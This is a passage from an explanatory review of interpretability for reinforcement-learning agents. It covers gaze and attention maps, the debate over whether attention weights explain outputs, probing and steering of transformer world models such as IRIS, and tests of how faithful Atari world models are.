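The training objective affects what a world model contains as well as where the agent looks. Freeman, Metz and Ha (2019), in *Learning to Predict Without Looking Ahead*, tested this with *observational dropout*. At each step, their agent receives a real observation with probability $p$. Otherwise it receives its world model's prediction, based on the previous observation (real or predicted) and the agent's last action. The agent isn't told which kind it has received. Freeman and colleagues trained the model and the policy together on the task's reward alone, with no reward for accurate predictions.

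The world models learned to predict only part of how their environments behaved. In one task, where a cart had to swing a hanging pole upright and balance it, the agent still succeeded when it saw only one frame in ten. Its model captured the difficult swing but could misplace the balance point, so that the pole came to rest at a tilt in its predictions. In a grid of apples and fires, a typical model predicted how the view would change when the agent moved down or right, but was unreliable in the other directions. In a car-racing game, the model tended to ignore the car's forward motion unless a turn was in view, yet the agent could drive the track with 70% of the frames missing.

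In the pole task, agents that saw most of the frames did not learn a useful world model, because they could do the task without one. LEAP's oracle, which had the true maps, likewise never learned to use its camera.

Freeman and colleagues' agent does not choose when or where to look, so it has no gaze map. But its world model shows why a dark area on a gaze map is hard to interpret when the task's reward has shaped both an agent's gaze and its memory. The agent may be able to predict that area well, or it may never have needed to predict it, and it could play well in either case.

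### What to find out before interpreting a gaze map

The first thing a reader needs to know is what made the agent look.

| What trained the looking | What a bright patch marks | What a dark patch can be |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise | A place where the agent expects its prediction to be wrong | Something it predicts well, or an object it has no reason to expect |
| Newly seen space | Space not yet covered | Anything already seen, even if it has since moved |
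| Reward for the task | A view that helped the agent earn reward, if looking mattered | Something irrelevant, or known from another source |
| Improvement in an answer | A place that should improve the answer | Something irrelevant, or something just examined |
| Demonstrations | A place where the demonstrator tended to look | A place the demonstrator had no need to check |

Interpreting a gaze map also requires knowing how soon a look must help in order to be rewarded. FoAViS credits each glimpse only with the improvement that immediately follows, so its policy has no incentive to look somewhere that will be useful only several glimpses later. LEAP also counts later rewards, discounted by 1% per step, so a reward ten seconds away still counts for about 37% of its full value. A robot trained this way may look at a bridge long before reaching it, and what it does next may not show why it looked.

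Readers can roughly estimate how much performance depends on where the agent looks by comparing the learned gaze with random glimpses or a fixed camera. Random glimpses turned near-perfect play in Pong into near-total defeat, so the reward strongly influenced where GBAC looked in that game. They made little difference in CarRacing, so explaining that gaze map in detail would need evidence beyond the map itself.

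## Soft attention as a bottleneck, and whether its weights explain the output

In *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*, Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019) built an agent for Atari video games. It receives the whole frame at every step, but the part of its network that chooses the action gets only a few weighted averages of the frame. The weights form the agent's attention map. This is the strongest case for interpretability built into an agent, because the agent computes the map as part of choosing an action, whereas other maps are worked out afterwards by researchers.

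The game's reward trains the agent's whole network, which outputs a policy and a *value*, an estimate of future reward. The agent has no separately trained world model, and no part of the network learns to predict the next frame.

### From the frame to the move

Each frame first passes through the *vision core*, a stack of convolutions followed by a recurrent layer that keeps its own grid-shaped memory. The vision core turns a colour frame of 210 by 160 pixels into a grid of 27 by 20 cells with 128 numbers each. Eight of these numbers are the cell's *key*, which the agent uses to decide how much weight the cell gets. The other 120 are its *value*, which here means the content that the agent passes on. The agent extends both the key and the value with the same 64 numbers, which encode the cell's position in the grid.

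A second recurrent network holds the agent's main memory and chooses its moves. From its state at the previous step, the agent computes four *queries* of 72 numbers each. For each query $q$, it compares the query with every cell's key $K_{ij}$, turns the scores into weights that sum to one (an operation called *softmax*), and uses the weights to average the values $V_{ij}$:

$$\tilde{A}_{ij} = \sum_l q_l K_{ijl}, \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(\tilde{A}_{ij})}{\sum_{i'j'} \exp(\tilde{A}_{i'j'})}, \qquad a_c = \sum_{ij} A_{ij} V_{ijc}$$

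The weights $A_{ij}$ are the attention map, and $a$ is the *answer*. The queries depend only on memory, as a glimpse heatmap does, but the keys come partly from the new frame, so a new enemy can attract attention in the same step it appears.

In an invented example, each of three cells has a key of two numbers, one for "looks like an enemy" and one for "is on the left". The query is (3, 1), so it puts most of the weight on looking like an enemy and a little on being on the left.

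| Cell | Key | Score | Weight | Column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy on the left | (1, 1) | 4 | 0.705 | 2 |
| Enemy on the right | (1, 0) | 3 | 0.260 | 9 |
| Wall on the left | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.035 | 1 |

If the values contain only the column number, the answer is 0.705 × 2 + 0.260 × 9 + 0.035 × 1, or about 3.8, and there is no enemy at that position. The real agent encodes position with 64 wave-shaped patterns instead of one number, but it averages them in the same way. Mott and colleagues argue that this averaging pushes training towards maps that don't blur useful information together. In the frames they examined, some of the four maps were sharply peaked and others were more diffuse.

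The averaging reduces the grid of values from 99,360 numbers, counting the position codes, to four answers totalling 736 numbers. The second network receives these answers, the queries, and the last move and reward. Despite the bottleneck, the agent's median score over 57 games was 407% of a human player's, compared with 285% for a similar agent without attention or memory. It did much worse than that agent in some games, such as Chopper Command, where it scored 12% and the other agent scored 5,885%.

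### Paths, trip wires, and "what" and "where"

The maps usually highlighted the player's character, enemies, useful objects and the score. Mott and colleagues also saw three more surprising patterns.

In the maze games Ms. Pacman and Alien, the attention maps showed bright paths running from the character along the corridors. Mott and colleagues describe this as the agent scanning possible future routes for enemies. When a ghost appeared on one path, the agent produced or followed another.

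In games with balls or bullets, attention often rested on an empty point that an object was about to cross. The paper calls these points *trip wires*. In Space Invaders, the player's ship had a trip wire on each side that moved with it, and when a bullet crossed one, the ship moved the other way. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle, attention began as a broad patch around the ball and then narrowed to a point on its path. The paddle moved when the ball reached that point.

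The third pattern concerns why a cell is bright. A cell's score is the sum of a content part ("what") and a position part ("where"), so researchers can calculate each part's share. For the enemy on the right in the example, the parts are 3 and 0. Because the softmax uses exponentials, content contributes about 20 times as much as position ($e^3$ versus $e^0$). Mott and colleagues colour a cell fully red when content outweighs position by more than ten to one, and fully blue when position outweighs content by that much. In the driving game Enduro, one query scanned the horizon and then tracked oncoming cars by content. Another attended by position to the road just ahead of the player's car, whatever was there.

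### The tests of the maps

Mott and colleagues tested whether the agent responded to what it attended to by drawing an extra fish into the frames of Seaquest, a submarine game in which the player shoots fish. The fish came from the left at the start of the episode, which never happened in training. The agent attended to it, moved towards it, fired and turned away. The fish existed only in the frames, so the shot didn't destroy it, and the agent turned back and fired again.

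This is good evidence that the agent wasn't replaying a memorised sequence of moves. The network's design also guarantees that any information about the fish that influenced the move passed through the weighted averages. But the test doesn't show that this information came from the bright cells over the fish. One could test that by setting the weights of those cells to zero and checking whether the agent still fired.

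Mott and colleagues next compared the maps with *perturbation saliency*, a method from *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* by Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017). It blurs one spot $(i,j)$ in the newest frame $I_t$ and measures how much the policy changes:

$$I'_t = I_t \odot (1 - M_{ij}) + B(I_t) \odot M_{ij}, \qquad S_{ij} = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \pi(I_1, \dots, I_t) - \pi(I_1, \dots, I'_t) \rVert^2$$

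$B(I_t)$ is a blurred copy of the frame, $M_{ij}$ is a mask that fades out around the chosen spot, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. Mott and colleagues use the move probabilities as $\pi$. If blurring a ghost changes the probabilities of two moves from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.5 each, the saliency at that spot is 0.09. Replacing $\pi$ with the value estimate gives a second map.

Greydanus and colleagues had checked the method on agents with a known flaw. They added pixels at the top of the screen that encoded an expert's preferred move, then trained agents to copy the expert. The saliency maps showed that these agents relied on the hints, whereas agents trained with random hint pixels relied on the game.

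In Ms. Pacman, the saliency maps matched the attention maps well. The policy was most sensitive to the area around the character, which one attention map also highlighted. Another attention map, which scanned further along the corridors, matched the saliency for the value estimate. In this kind of agent, the value estimate is a forecast of reward that helps train the policy but doesn't choose the move. The map that looks most like planning therefore has its clearest measured effect on the value estimate. It could still affect later moves through the memory that the policy and value estimate share.

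Mott and colleagues also trained two agents whose attention did not depend on memory. One used the same learned queries at every step, and the other weighted cells by the size of their keys. The original agent clearly outscored both in five of seven games and matched them in Enduro. In Seaquest, however, it scored 28% of human level, against 1,436% for the agent with fixed queries. Mott and colleagues suggest that enemies in Seaquest follow such a regular pattern that the agent has little need for decisions that build on one another. The results show that letting memory guide attention usually improves play, but they don't show that an attention map explains why the agent made a move.

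The most direct test of the weights is in the paper's appendix. Mott and colleagues set every weight below a tenth of the map's maximum to zero, rescaled the rest, and let the agent play.

| Game | Score with small weights removed, relative to normal |
|---|---|
| Breakout | 88% ± 11% |
| Ms. Pacman | 89% ± 13% |
| Seaquest | 116% ± 29% |
| Space Invaders | 98% ± 12% |

The agent therefore gets most of what it needs from the bright cells, although a moderate loss in Breakout and Ms. Pacman is still possible given the uncertainties.

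### What a bright cell contains

A reader of the map also has to assume that the information in a bright cell came from the part of the frame that the cell covers. This assumption is less safe because the vision core mixes information from different places before the attention step.

The reach of this mixing can be calculated from the published layer sizes. Neighbouring cells are 8 pixels apart, so each cell stands for a patch of 8 by 8 pixels. But because the convolutions overlap, a cell can draw on 36 by 36 pixels within a single step, an area about 20 times as large. The recurrent layer then lets information spread one more cell in every direction at each step. After ten steps, a cell can contain information that began ten cells away, which is half the width of the screen. So if the attention map is bright over an empty corridor, the cell there could be carrying information about a ghost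 in another corridor where the map is dark.

These figures are upper limits, and the trained agent may mix much less. A researcher could measure the mixing by blurring everything outside the pixels under the bright cells, in both the current and earlier frames. If the agent then chose different moves, the bright cells must have contained information from elsewhere. Removing small weights can't reveal this, because the mixing happens before the weights are applied.

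Pham and Cangelosi (2025), in *Pay Attention to What and Where?*, found signs of a related problem in the published maps. In Space Invaders, one map placed the attention above and to the left of the enemies, and another placed it below and to the left. They blame the overlapping convolutions, which blur the link between a cell and its pixels and can place one object in several cells. They could not relate some other maps to the scene at all, including some from Boxing and Crazy Climber. Mott and colleagues' agent scored more than six times human level in both games, so the difficulty isn't limited to games it played badly.

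Their own network uses convolutions that do not overlap until after it has applied attention, so each cell contains only its own patch of the input. This design removes most of the spatial mixing before attention. They report scores similar to those of an ordinary convolutional network with attention, and clear maps in all 57 games, although they judged the maps by eye. Their network also keeps the cells separate after weighting them, instead of summing them, so later layers could amplify a cell with a small weight. The map therefore doesn't mark a bottleneck as it does in Mott and colleagues' agent.

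Dark areas can also affect a move through memory. This agent can avoid a ghost it remembers without giving it any weight now, just as a glimpse agent can remember a goal it no longer looks at. Perturbation saliency can miss this too, because the formula blurs only the newest frame and leaves information from earlier frames intact.

That may explain a strange result from Pong. Greydanus and colleagues' agent, which also has a memory, beat the built-in opponent more than 95% of the time. Yet as the ball approached, its policy was sensitive to its own paddle but hardly to the ball. They concluded that the ball and the opponent move so predictably that the agent barely needs to check them. The agent's move could still depend on where the ball was a few frames earlier. In a preliminary test, they shrank the values in the agent's memory by 1% and found that the policy changed most just before the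 ball reached the paddle. They caution that any disturbance might change the policy most at that moment.

### Is a trip wire a prediction?

Attention to an empty point could reflect a prediction of where the ball will go, or a learned reflex in which the agent watches a fixed spot near the paddle and moves when something appears there. A reflex would easily explain the trip wires in Space Invaders, which travel with the ship. The narrowing patch in Breakout follows the ball's path more closely, but the agent could have learned which spot to watch for each common approach of the ball without working out its path.

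Perturbation saliency can't settle the matter. Blurring a patch of plain black background leaves it black, so an empty trip wire has almost no saliency, even if a ball appearing there would immediately change the agent's move. Mott and colleagues favour attention maps for a similar reason, because saliency can't reveal decisions based on something's absence. Blurring can also add something new to the image. In *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (2019), some robot agents mistook the blurred spot for their target, so the researchers filled it from an average image instead.

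A better experiment would hide the ball before it reached the trip wire and vary its speed. Suppose the ball normally reaches the wire 10 steps after it disappears, or 20 steps at half speed. An agent that responds to seeing the ball at the wire would not move in either case. An agent that has learned a fixed delay would move after 10 steps in both. An agent that predicts the ball's path would move after about 10 steps in the first case and 20 in the second.

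The experimenter could make the test harder by letting the hidden ball bounce off a side wall, so that extending a straight line would give the wrong answer. But an agent that normally predicts the ball's path might still fail because a vanishing ball is unfamiliar. Training another copy of the agent on games in which the ball sometimes flickers would help rule this out. Success would show that the agent had learned to predict the ball from reward alone, much as Freeman and colleagues' agents learned useful parts of their environments.

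### The dispute over attention as explanation

Language researchers had a long argument about whether attention weights explain a network's output, beginning with Jain and Wallace's *Attention is not Explanation* (2019). Most of the networks in that paper had the same basic order of operations as Mott and colleagues' agent. A recurrent encoder read a text in both directions and produced a vector for each word, attention averaged the vectors, and a final layer made the prediction.

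They argued that if attention explains a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance. They compared the weights with the prediction's gradient, which measures how much the prediction responds to a small change in each word. The table gives Kendall's $\tau$, another rank correlation. The second column is for a simpler encoder that processes each word separately.

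| Texts | Recurrent encoder | Separate words |
|---|---|---|
| Negative film reviews | 0.37 | 0.65 |
| Newsgroup posts about baseball | 0.08 | 0.65 |
| Hospital notes on acute anaemia | 0.42 | 0.81 |
| Questions that need two supporting facts | 0.17 | 0.84 |

The agreement was much better when the model did not mix information between words before attention. Jain and Wallace suggest that the recurrent encoder weakens the agreement, because the vector at one word can contain information from all the others. The vision core could cause the same problem in Mott and colleagues' maps. Jain and Wallace accept that gradients are an imperfect measure of importance, and that many irrelevant words could lower the correlation. But gradients agreed better with the effect of deleting words than attention did, so noise alone is unlikely to explain attention's weaker agreement.

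They also argued that a different attention map should produce a different prediction. They shuffled each text's weights 100 times, leaving the word vectors unchanged, and often found little effect on the prediction. They then searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while leaving the prediction almost unchanged. For one negative film review, the original map highlighted "waste" and the new one highlighted "was", yet the network gave the review the same 1% chance of being positive. There were exceptions, notably hospital notes that indicated diabetes, where a few words probably determined the prediction.

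In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) found Jain and Wallace's evidence on correlation convincing but objected to the altered maps. Jain and Wallace had changed the weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained network would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that finding a second explanation doesn't make the first one false.

Their first experiment tested whether the networks needed attention. With equal weights on every word, the score for sorting news articles fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, where 1 is perfect, so shuffling the weights could hardly have done much harm on that task. The score for detecting diabetes in notes fell further, from 0.775 to 0.706. They also trained the same network from eight random starting points to see how much its maps varied naturally. For notes without diabetes, the maps varied considerably, which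 made Jain and Wallace's very different maps less striking.

Next they trained a whole network to imitate the original's predictions with a different attention map. For each text, it minimised

$$\text{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

The first term is the difference between the new network's predictions and the original's, the second rewards a difference between their attention weights, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. On film reviews, one such network matched the original's accuracy although its attention maps were far from the original's (0.405, where the maximum is 0.69). But it was harder to move the maps away from the original than Jain and Wallace's method had suggested.

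Finally, they gave various attention weights to a simple network that processes each word on its own, and measured how well it classified the texts.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Film-review sentences | Full film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original recurrent network | 0.753 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
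| Network trained to have different maps | 0.503 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped the most, so they must contain information about which words matter. The alternative weights were usually much worse, though on the anaemia notes they did as well as the original ones.

The two sides disagree more about what counts as an explanation than about the evidence. Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguish a *plausible* explanation, which makes sense to people, from a *faithful* one, which describes how the network reached its output. They agree that their trained alternatives are a reason for caution about treating an attention map as the one faithful account. Their strongest positive result is that the weights pick out useful words, which is a weaker claim than "the network made its prediction because of those words" or "the agent dodged because it saw the bullet."

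Even plausible explanations need testing on people. When Greydanus and colleagues showed 31 students videos of two Breakout agents, 35.5% correctly identified the agent that did not rely on hint pixels as the more robust one. With saliency maps added, 58.1% did. Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, studied tasks in which attention agreed with other measures of importance, but still concluded from experiments with people that attention maps were not suitable for increasing trust in a network or reliance on it.

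*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) asks why anyone should use attention to find which inputs mattered when saliency methods exist for that purpose. The trip wires are a partial answer, since an attention map can show that an agent is monitoring a place where nothing has happened yet. Jain and Wallace point to hard attention, which glimpse agents use, as another option.

### Newer tests of attention weights

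Removing inputs to test whether attention weights explain the output has given mixed results. The review *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes 2019 experiments by Serrano and Smith in which deleting words with high attention often made little difference, while deleting words with low attention sometimes caused severe failures.

Erel, Dünkel and colleagues (2025), in *Attention (as Discrete-Time Markov) Chains*, obtained a better result for attention in image classifiers, where patches of a picture attend to one another over many layers. They blocked attention to more and more patches, starting with those they ranked highest, and averaged the share of the original accuracy that remained. A lower average means the ranking put more important patches first.

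| Order in which patches were blocked | ViT classifiers | DINOv2 classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Most total attention received | 0.27 | 0.71 |
| Most attention, counting indirect paths | 0.26 | 0.64 |

The indirect ranking places a patch higher if the patches that attend to it also receive a lot of attention. It was slightly better for one family of classifiers and clearly better for the other. Both attention rankings did far better than chance, so attention identified patches whose removal harmed the classifier. But a patch in a later layer already contains information from other patches, so this doesn't show that the important information came from the pixels at that location.

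Dangal and Shakya (2026) increased attention instead of removing it. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* examines how language models use articles, prepositions and punctuation. Adding a constant to the scores of these words before the softmax raised the attention on them by 16–24% at a distance of five tokens (words or parts of words). Predictions from GPT-2 and the smaller of two LLaMA models showed no effect. In OPT, the effects roughly cancelled out, and the larger LLaMA showed early signs of harm.

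The words themselves did matter in some cases. Adding commas between clauses made the models' predictions more accurate over distances of 40 to 80 tokens. Dangal and Shakya conclude that such words contribute through what the network has computed at their positions, not through how much attention they receive. The evidence is limited, since they ran each LLaMA test only twice and did not confirm that attention had increased at the longer distances where they looked for effects.

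The two findings are compatible, because putting extra weight on content the network already has enough of may change the output very little, while blocking a cell that holds unique information can change it a lot.

For reinforcement learning, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) proposed a more systematic approach in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They use "attention" to mean saliency computed from outside the agent. They add up the saliency on each object in a fixed set of frames, track the totals through training, and repeat the analysis with several saliency methods. They also compare agents trained with different rewards or algorithms, and check whether differences in saliency accompany differences in behaviour. They state that the totals alone can't establish that the policy uses an object, and cite an earlier finding that researchers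 had experimentally verified only 7% of the claims they based on saliency maps.

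## Attention inside transformer world models, compared with probes and interventions

A *transformer* is a network that uses soft attention to pass information between the items of a sequence. If an agent's world model is a transformer, attention helps compute its predictions, so the attention weights might be a better guide to what the agent knows than those of an agent with no world model. In the most direct check so far, on two Atari games, the models' internal states contained the positions of game objects, but the evidence about what the attention maps mean was much weaker.

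### How IRIS turns a frame into tokens

*Transformers are Sample-Efficient World Models* (Micheli, Alonso and Fleuret, 2022) introduced IRIS, an Atari agent that trains inside its own world model. After the equivalent of two hours of play, IRIS outscored humans in 10 of 26 games.

The first part of the world model is a *tokeniser*, which compresses each frame into a few whole numbers called tokens. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) examined a version that turns a frame of 64 by 64 pixels into a 4 by 4 grid of tokens. Each token is one of 512 entries in a learned vocabulary, which takes 9 bits to specify, so the whole frame must fit in 144 bits. A ball of a few pixels shares its token with everything else in the same sixteenth of the screen.

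The second part is the transformer. As *Efficient World Models with Context-Aware Tokenization* (2024) explains, it reads a sequence in which the agent's action follows the tokens of each frame:

$$(z_0^1,\dots,z_0^{16},\,a_0,\,z_1^1,\dots,z_1^{16},\,a_1,\dots)$$

The transformer predicts the 16 tokens of the next frame one at a time, adding each to the sequence before predicting the next. A decoder can then convert the tokens into an image.

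At every position, the transformer uses the same kind of attention as Mott and colleagues' agent, but over that token and the earlier ones instead of the cells of a frame. Each of the 10 layers has four parallel units, called *heads*, that do this with different learned weights, so the model has 40 heads. A head's attention weights on the 16 tokens of one frame make a 4-by-4 heatmap. Bright squares mark tokens with a large weight in the model's prediction of the next frame. A separate network chooses the agent's moves.

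### What the probes found

Zhang trained probes on IRIS and on DIAMOND, a world model that generates each frame by starting from noise and gradually removing it. Both models had learned Breakout and Pong. The probes predicted the positions of the ball and paddles, and the score in Breakout, from the models' internal values on 10,000 frames per game. The correct positions and scores came from the game console's memory.

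The score for a probe is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (y - \hat{y})^2}{\sum (y - \bar{y})^2}$$

where $y$ is the true value, $\hat{y}$ the probe's answer and $\bar{y}$ the average. A perfect probe scores 1, one that always answers with the average scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. The table gives the linear probes' results for Breakout, using the best layer of each model.

| What the probe read | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle | Score |
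|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRIS | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.9994 | 1.0000 |
| DIAMOND | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.9989 | 0.9998 |
| A randomly initialised model | −1.21 | −1.22 | −1.14 | −1.18 |
| Shuffled answers | −0.51 | −0.49 | −0.53 | −0.52 |

The paddle and score results show almost nothing about the models, because a linear probe can read both nearly perfectly from the raw pixels. These results therefore fail Li and colleagues' condition that an equally simple probe must not succeed on the input. The ball results meet the condition, although the ball's vertical position can be read only roughly. With an R² of 0.58, the typical error is still 65% of the error from always guessing the average height.

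Even for the ball, the comparison with pixels may exaggerate what the models add. The pixel probe's score of −1.31 is far worse than a constant guess would get, a typical sign of overfitting. A colour frame has 12,288 values, more than the number of frames, so a linear probe can fit its training frames by coincidence and then fail on new ones. Zhang used the same mild penalty against overfitting for every linear probe. A stronger penalty should bring the pixel score up to at least about zero, and a small nonlinear probe on the pixels might do much better. A well-tuned probe should also score about zero on shuffled answers, but the score was about −0.5.

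Zhang tested each probe on held-out frames, but does not say whether they came from different episodes from the training frames. Neighbouring frames of a video game are nearly identical, so a probe can look better than it is if one frame is in the training set and the next is in the test set.

A probe on the tokeniser alone scored 0.83 for the ball's horizontal position, and probes on the transformer's ten layers scored between 0.84 and 0.85. The transformer, which makes IRIS's predictions, therefore added almost nothing to what the probe could read. Zhang suggests that the tokeniser handles positions and the transformer handles change over time, but acknowledges that probes for the current frame can't test this. Probing for the ball's direction, or for its position several frames ahead, would reveal more about IRIS as a world model. Probing while something hides the ball would also help,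 by testing whether IRIS still represents it.

In DIAMOND, the result depended on the layer and the type of probe. The network first shrinks the image to a compact middle layer and then enlarges it again. A linear probe scored 0.81 for the ball's horizontal position in the middle layer but −0.27 in one of the later layers, where a small nonlinear probe scored 0.91. The later layer still held the position, but in a form that a linear probe couldn't use.

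Both models did better in Pong, where linear probes scored 0.97 for the ball in IRIS and 0.98 in DIAMOND. Zhang suggests that the ball is easier to represent there because the scene has no bricks.

### Pushing the internal state

To test whether IRIS uses the positions that the probes found, Zhang changed its internal state while it processed Breakout. If $\hat{w}$ is the direction that a probe uses to read the ball's position, the altered state is

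$$h' = h + \alpha \hat{w}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the push. Zhang measured how far the model's probabilities for the next tokens moved, using the KL divergence. Larger pushes changed the predictions more, with a correlation of 0.97 for the ball's horizontal position, its vertical position and the paddle. Zhang concludes that the model uses these representations.

The correlation can't support that conclusion, because nearly any direction would produce it. When a push of size $\alpha$ changes the predictions only slightly, the KL divergence is roughly $c\alpha^2$, where $c$ depends on the direction. For evenly spaced pushes starting from zero, the correlation between $\alpha$ and $c\alpha^2$ is about 0.97 whatever the value of $c$. A random direction with any effect on the output could therefore give the same figure that Zhang reports for the ball and the paddle, but Zhang did not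 test random directions.

The size of the effect is more informative, but it also needs a comparison. At a push of 40, the KL divergence was 0.033 for the paddle and 0.002 for the ball. For two equally likely tokens, those values correspond to shifting the odds from 50–50 to about 63–37 and 53–47, respectively. Zhang infers that the model relies more on the paddle than on the ball. But the internal state may naturally vary much more along one direction than the other, so the same push could represent different distances on the screen.

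A better test would compare each probe direction with many random ones, after scaling every push to the state's normal variation in that direction. It would also check what changed in the predictions, whereas Zhang measured only how much they changed. If the probe has found the representation that IRIS uses for the ball, a push to the right should move the ball right in the decoded next frame without moving the paddle or bricks. Mini and colleagues tested the maze agent more strictly, because they included control edits and checked the agent's preferred move.

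### Forty heads and one important corner

Zhang's attention analysis covers only IRIS. It starts with the entropy of each head's attention weights, which is low when a head concentrates on a few tokens. The 40 heads ranged from 1.0 to 1.75 nats, equivalent to spreading attention evenly over 2.7 to 5.8 tokens. Zhang gives the maximum as 2.83, the natural logarithm of 17, presumably for 16 image tokens and one action.

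These figures may make the heads look more selective than they are. A token in this kind of transformer can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the first token has one option, the second has two, and only the last has all 17. If Zhang averaged the entropy over all 17 positions, a head that spread its attention evenly over the available tokens would average 1.97. The least selective head, at 1.75, would then be close to even. Zhang does not say which positions the average includes.

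Zhang also averaged each head's attention to each of the 16 positions and found that the four most selective heads favoured different regions. The paper suggests that these heads track different game elements. But averaging over many frames is a poor way to detect tracking, because it would blur the map of a head that followed the ball around the screen, while a head that always attended to the same corner would have a sharp map. Detecting tracking requires checking whether a head gives a position more weight when the ball is there than when it is elsewhere.

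*StARformer* (2021) gives an example of such tracking in a transformer that chooses Breakout moves and has no world model. In the frames shown, one head's bright regions matched the ball, except when it was out of bounds, very close to the paddle or hard to distinguish among the bricks. Another head's pattern around the paddle varied with the move it was paired with. These are observations by eye from a single trajectory. *Transformer in Transformer as Backbone for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compares several agents, one of which, Catformer, scored well in Pong and Space Invaders although its saliency maps were disorganised. Good play therefore does not require orderly maps.

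Zhang next replaced one token at a time and measured how much the predictions changed. The replacement was zeros, an average token or a random entry from the vocabulary, and all three ranked the tokens' importance in nearly the same order. The most important token in Breakout was token 0, which covers part of the score and bricks. Replacing it changed about half of the predicted tokens, with a KL divergence above 1.0.

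The abstract describes tokens that contain objects as disproportionately important. Token 0 fits that description only if bricks and the score count as objects, and its importance doesn't show that the predictions depend mainly on the ball. Token order might also explain part of the result, because token 0 comes first and the predictions for every later token in the frame can depend on it. If Zhang counted changed predictions at all positions, replacing token 0 could affect more of them than replacing any other token. Shuffling the token order and retraining the model would show how much the order matters.

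Zhang then reports that the damage from replacing a token correlates with "ball distance", at about 0.56 in Breakout and 0.13 in Pong. Read literally, this means that tokens further from the ball matter more, which would fit the importance of token 0. Zhang may have meant closeness to the ball, but does not say so. In either case, a linear relation with distance accounts for about 31% of the variation in Breakout and less than 2% in Pong. Zhang suggests that information is less tied to location in simpler scenes. However, if the calculation used one value for each of the 16 tokens, the 95% confidence intervals would be about 0.09 to 0.83 in Breakout and −0.39 to 0.59 in Pong, and the difference between the games could be due to chance.

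None of these results links the attention maps to the probes. Zhang does not test whether a probe locates the ball better from tokens that receive more attention, or whether replacing those tokens does more damage. IRIS would be convenient for these tests because it uses only 16 tokens per frame. A researcher could rank each frame's tokens by a head's attention, by how well a probe on each token alone locates the ball, and by the damage from replacing each token, then compare the rankings as the ball moves.

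### Maps over time

Many transformer world models have attention maps over past steps, not over the screen. *Transformer-based World Models Are Happy With 100k Interactions* (2023) shows one for an imagined stretch of the shooting game Assault. The model gave a lot of weight to the current action and the last three states, and little to most earlier actions. Two large rewards also received high attention, which the paper says "confirms" that the model uses the rewards in its input. Confirming that would require changing those rewards and checking whether the prediction changed.

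*Decentralized Transformers with Centralized Aggregation are Sample-Efficient Multi-Agent World Models* (2024) describes two attention patterns in a world model of a multi-agent battle game. One head attended mainly to the last transition, and another showed regular stripes across several earlier observations. According to the paper, the first pattern means the model has learned that the next state depends only on the present one. But a head that always gave the most weight to the newest items, whatever they contained, would produce the same pattern.

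De Dios Allegue, He and Oliehoek (2025), in *Learning to Focus*, show how much of such a pattern can come from position alone. They worked with UniZero, an agent that plans with a transformer world model. Before the softmax, they added a term to each score that depends only on how far back an item is:

$$G_{ij} = -\frac{(i - j - \mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

Here $i$ is the current position, $j$ is the earlier one, and the head learns the preferred distance $\mu$ and the width $\sigma$. The heads start at $\mu = 6$ and $\sigma = 1$, so an item two positions back initially gets a term of −8. Its weight is then about 1/3,000 that of an equally relevant item six positions back. The change raised the average score on 26 Atari games from 0.13 to 0.23 of human level.

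In Pong, the learned distances started at 6 and stayed close to it. De Dios Allegue and colleagues say that this fits how far back the game's dependencies reach. However, the agent scored about the same when the distances started at 2 (−6.9) as when they started at 6 (−7.9), and both scores were well above the original agent's −14.5. A bright band six positions back may therefore mostly reflect the starting value the researchers chose.

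### World models with no attention map

*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) introduced DreamerV3, which learned over 150 tasks with the same settings and was the first agent to collect diamonds in the game Minecraft from scratch. It keeps its memory in a recurrent network. *When in Doubt, Think Slow* (2024) gives the equations:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}), \qquad \hat{z}_t \sim p(\hat{z}_t \mid h_t), \qquad z_t \sim q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)$$

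This is the general scheme from Oh's tutorial. Here $h_t$ is the recurrent state, $a_{t-1}$ is the previous action, $\hat{z}_t$ is the predicted compressed observation, and $z_t$ is the compressed observation computed with the new image $x_t$. The equations contain no weights over places or past steps, so the memory produces no attention map. A researcher can still probe $h_t$, decode the state into an image, or compute a saliency map from outside.

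### Strong players with weak world models

Even when a world model has attention maps, they may explain little about how well the agent plays. In *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained five agents in the usual way, alternating between real play, updates to the world model and practice inside it. They then froze each world model and trained a new policy entirely inside it, using the agent's own learning method. A policy trained in a good simulator of Pong should also play well in the real game. Pong scores run from −21 to 21.

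| Agent | Type of world model | Original policy | New policy from the frozen model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | Recurrent network | −5.5 | −20.9 |
| DIAMOND | Diffusion (removes noise) | 19.7 | −9.6 |
| TWISTER | Transformer | 17.7 | −13.3 |
| Simulus | RetNet, an alternative to the transformer | 20.8 | −11.6 |
| STORM | Transformer | 18.7 | −21.0 |

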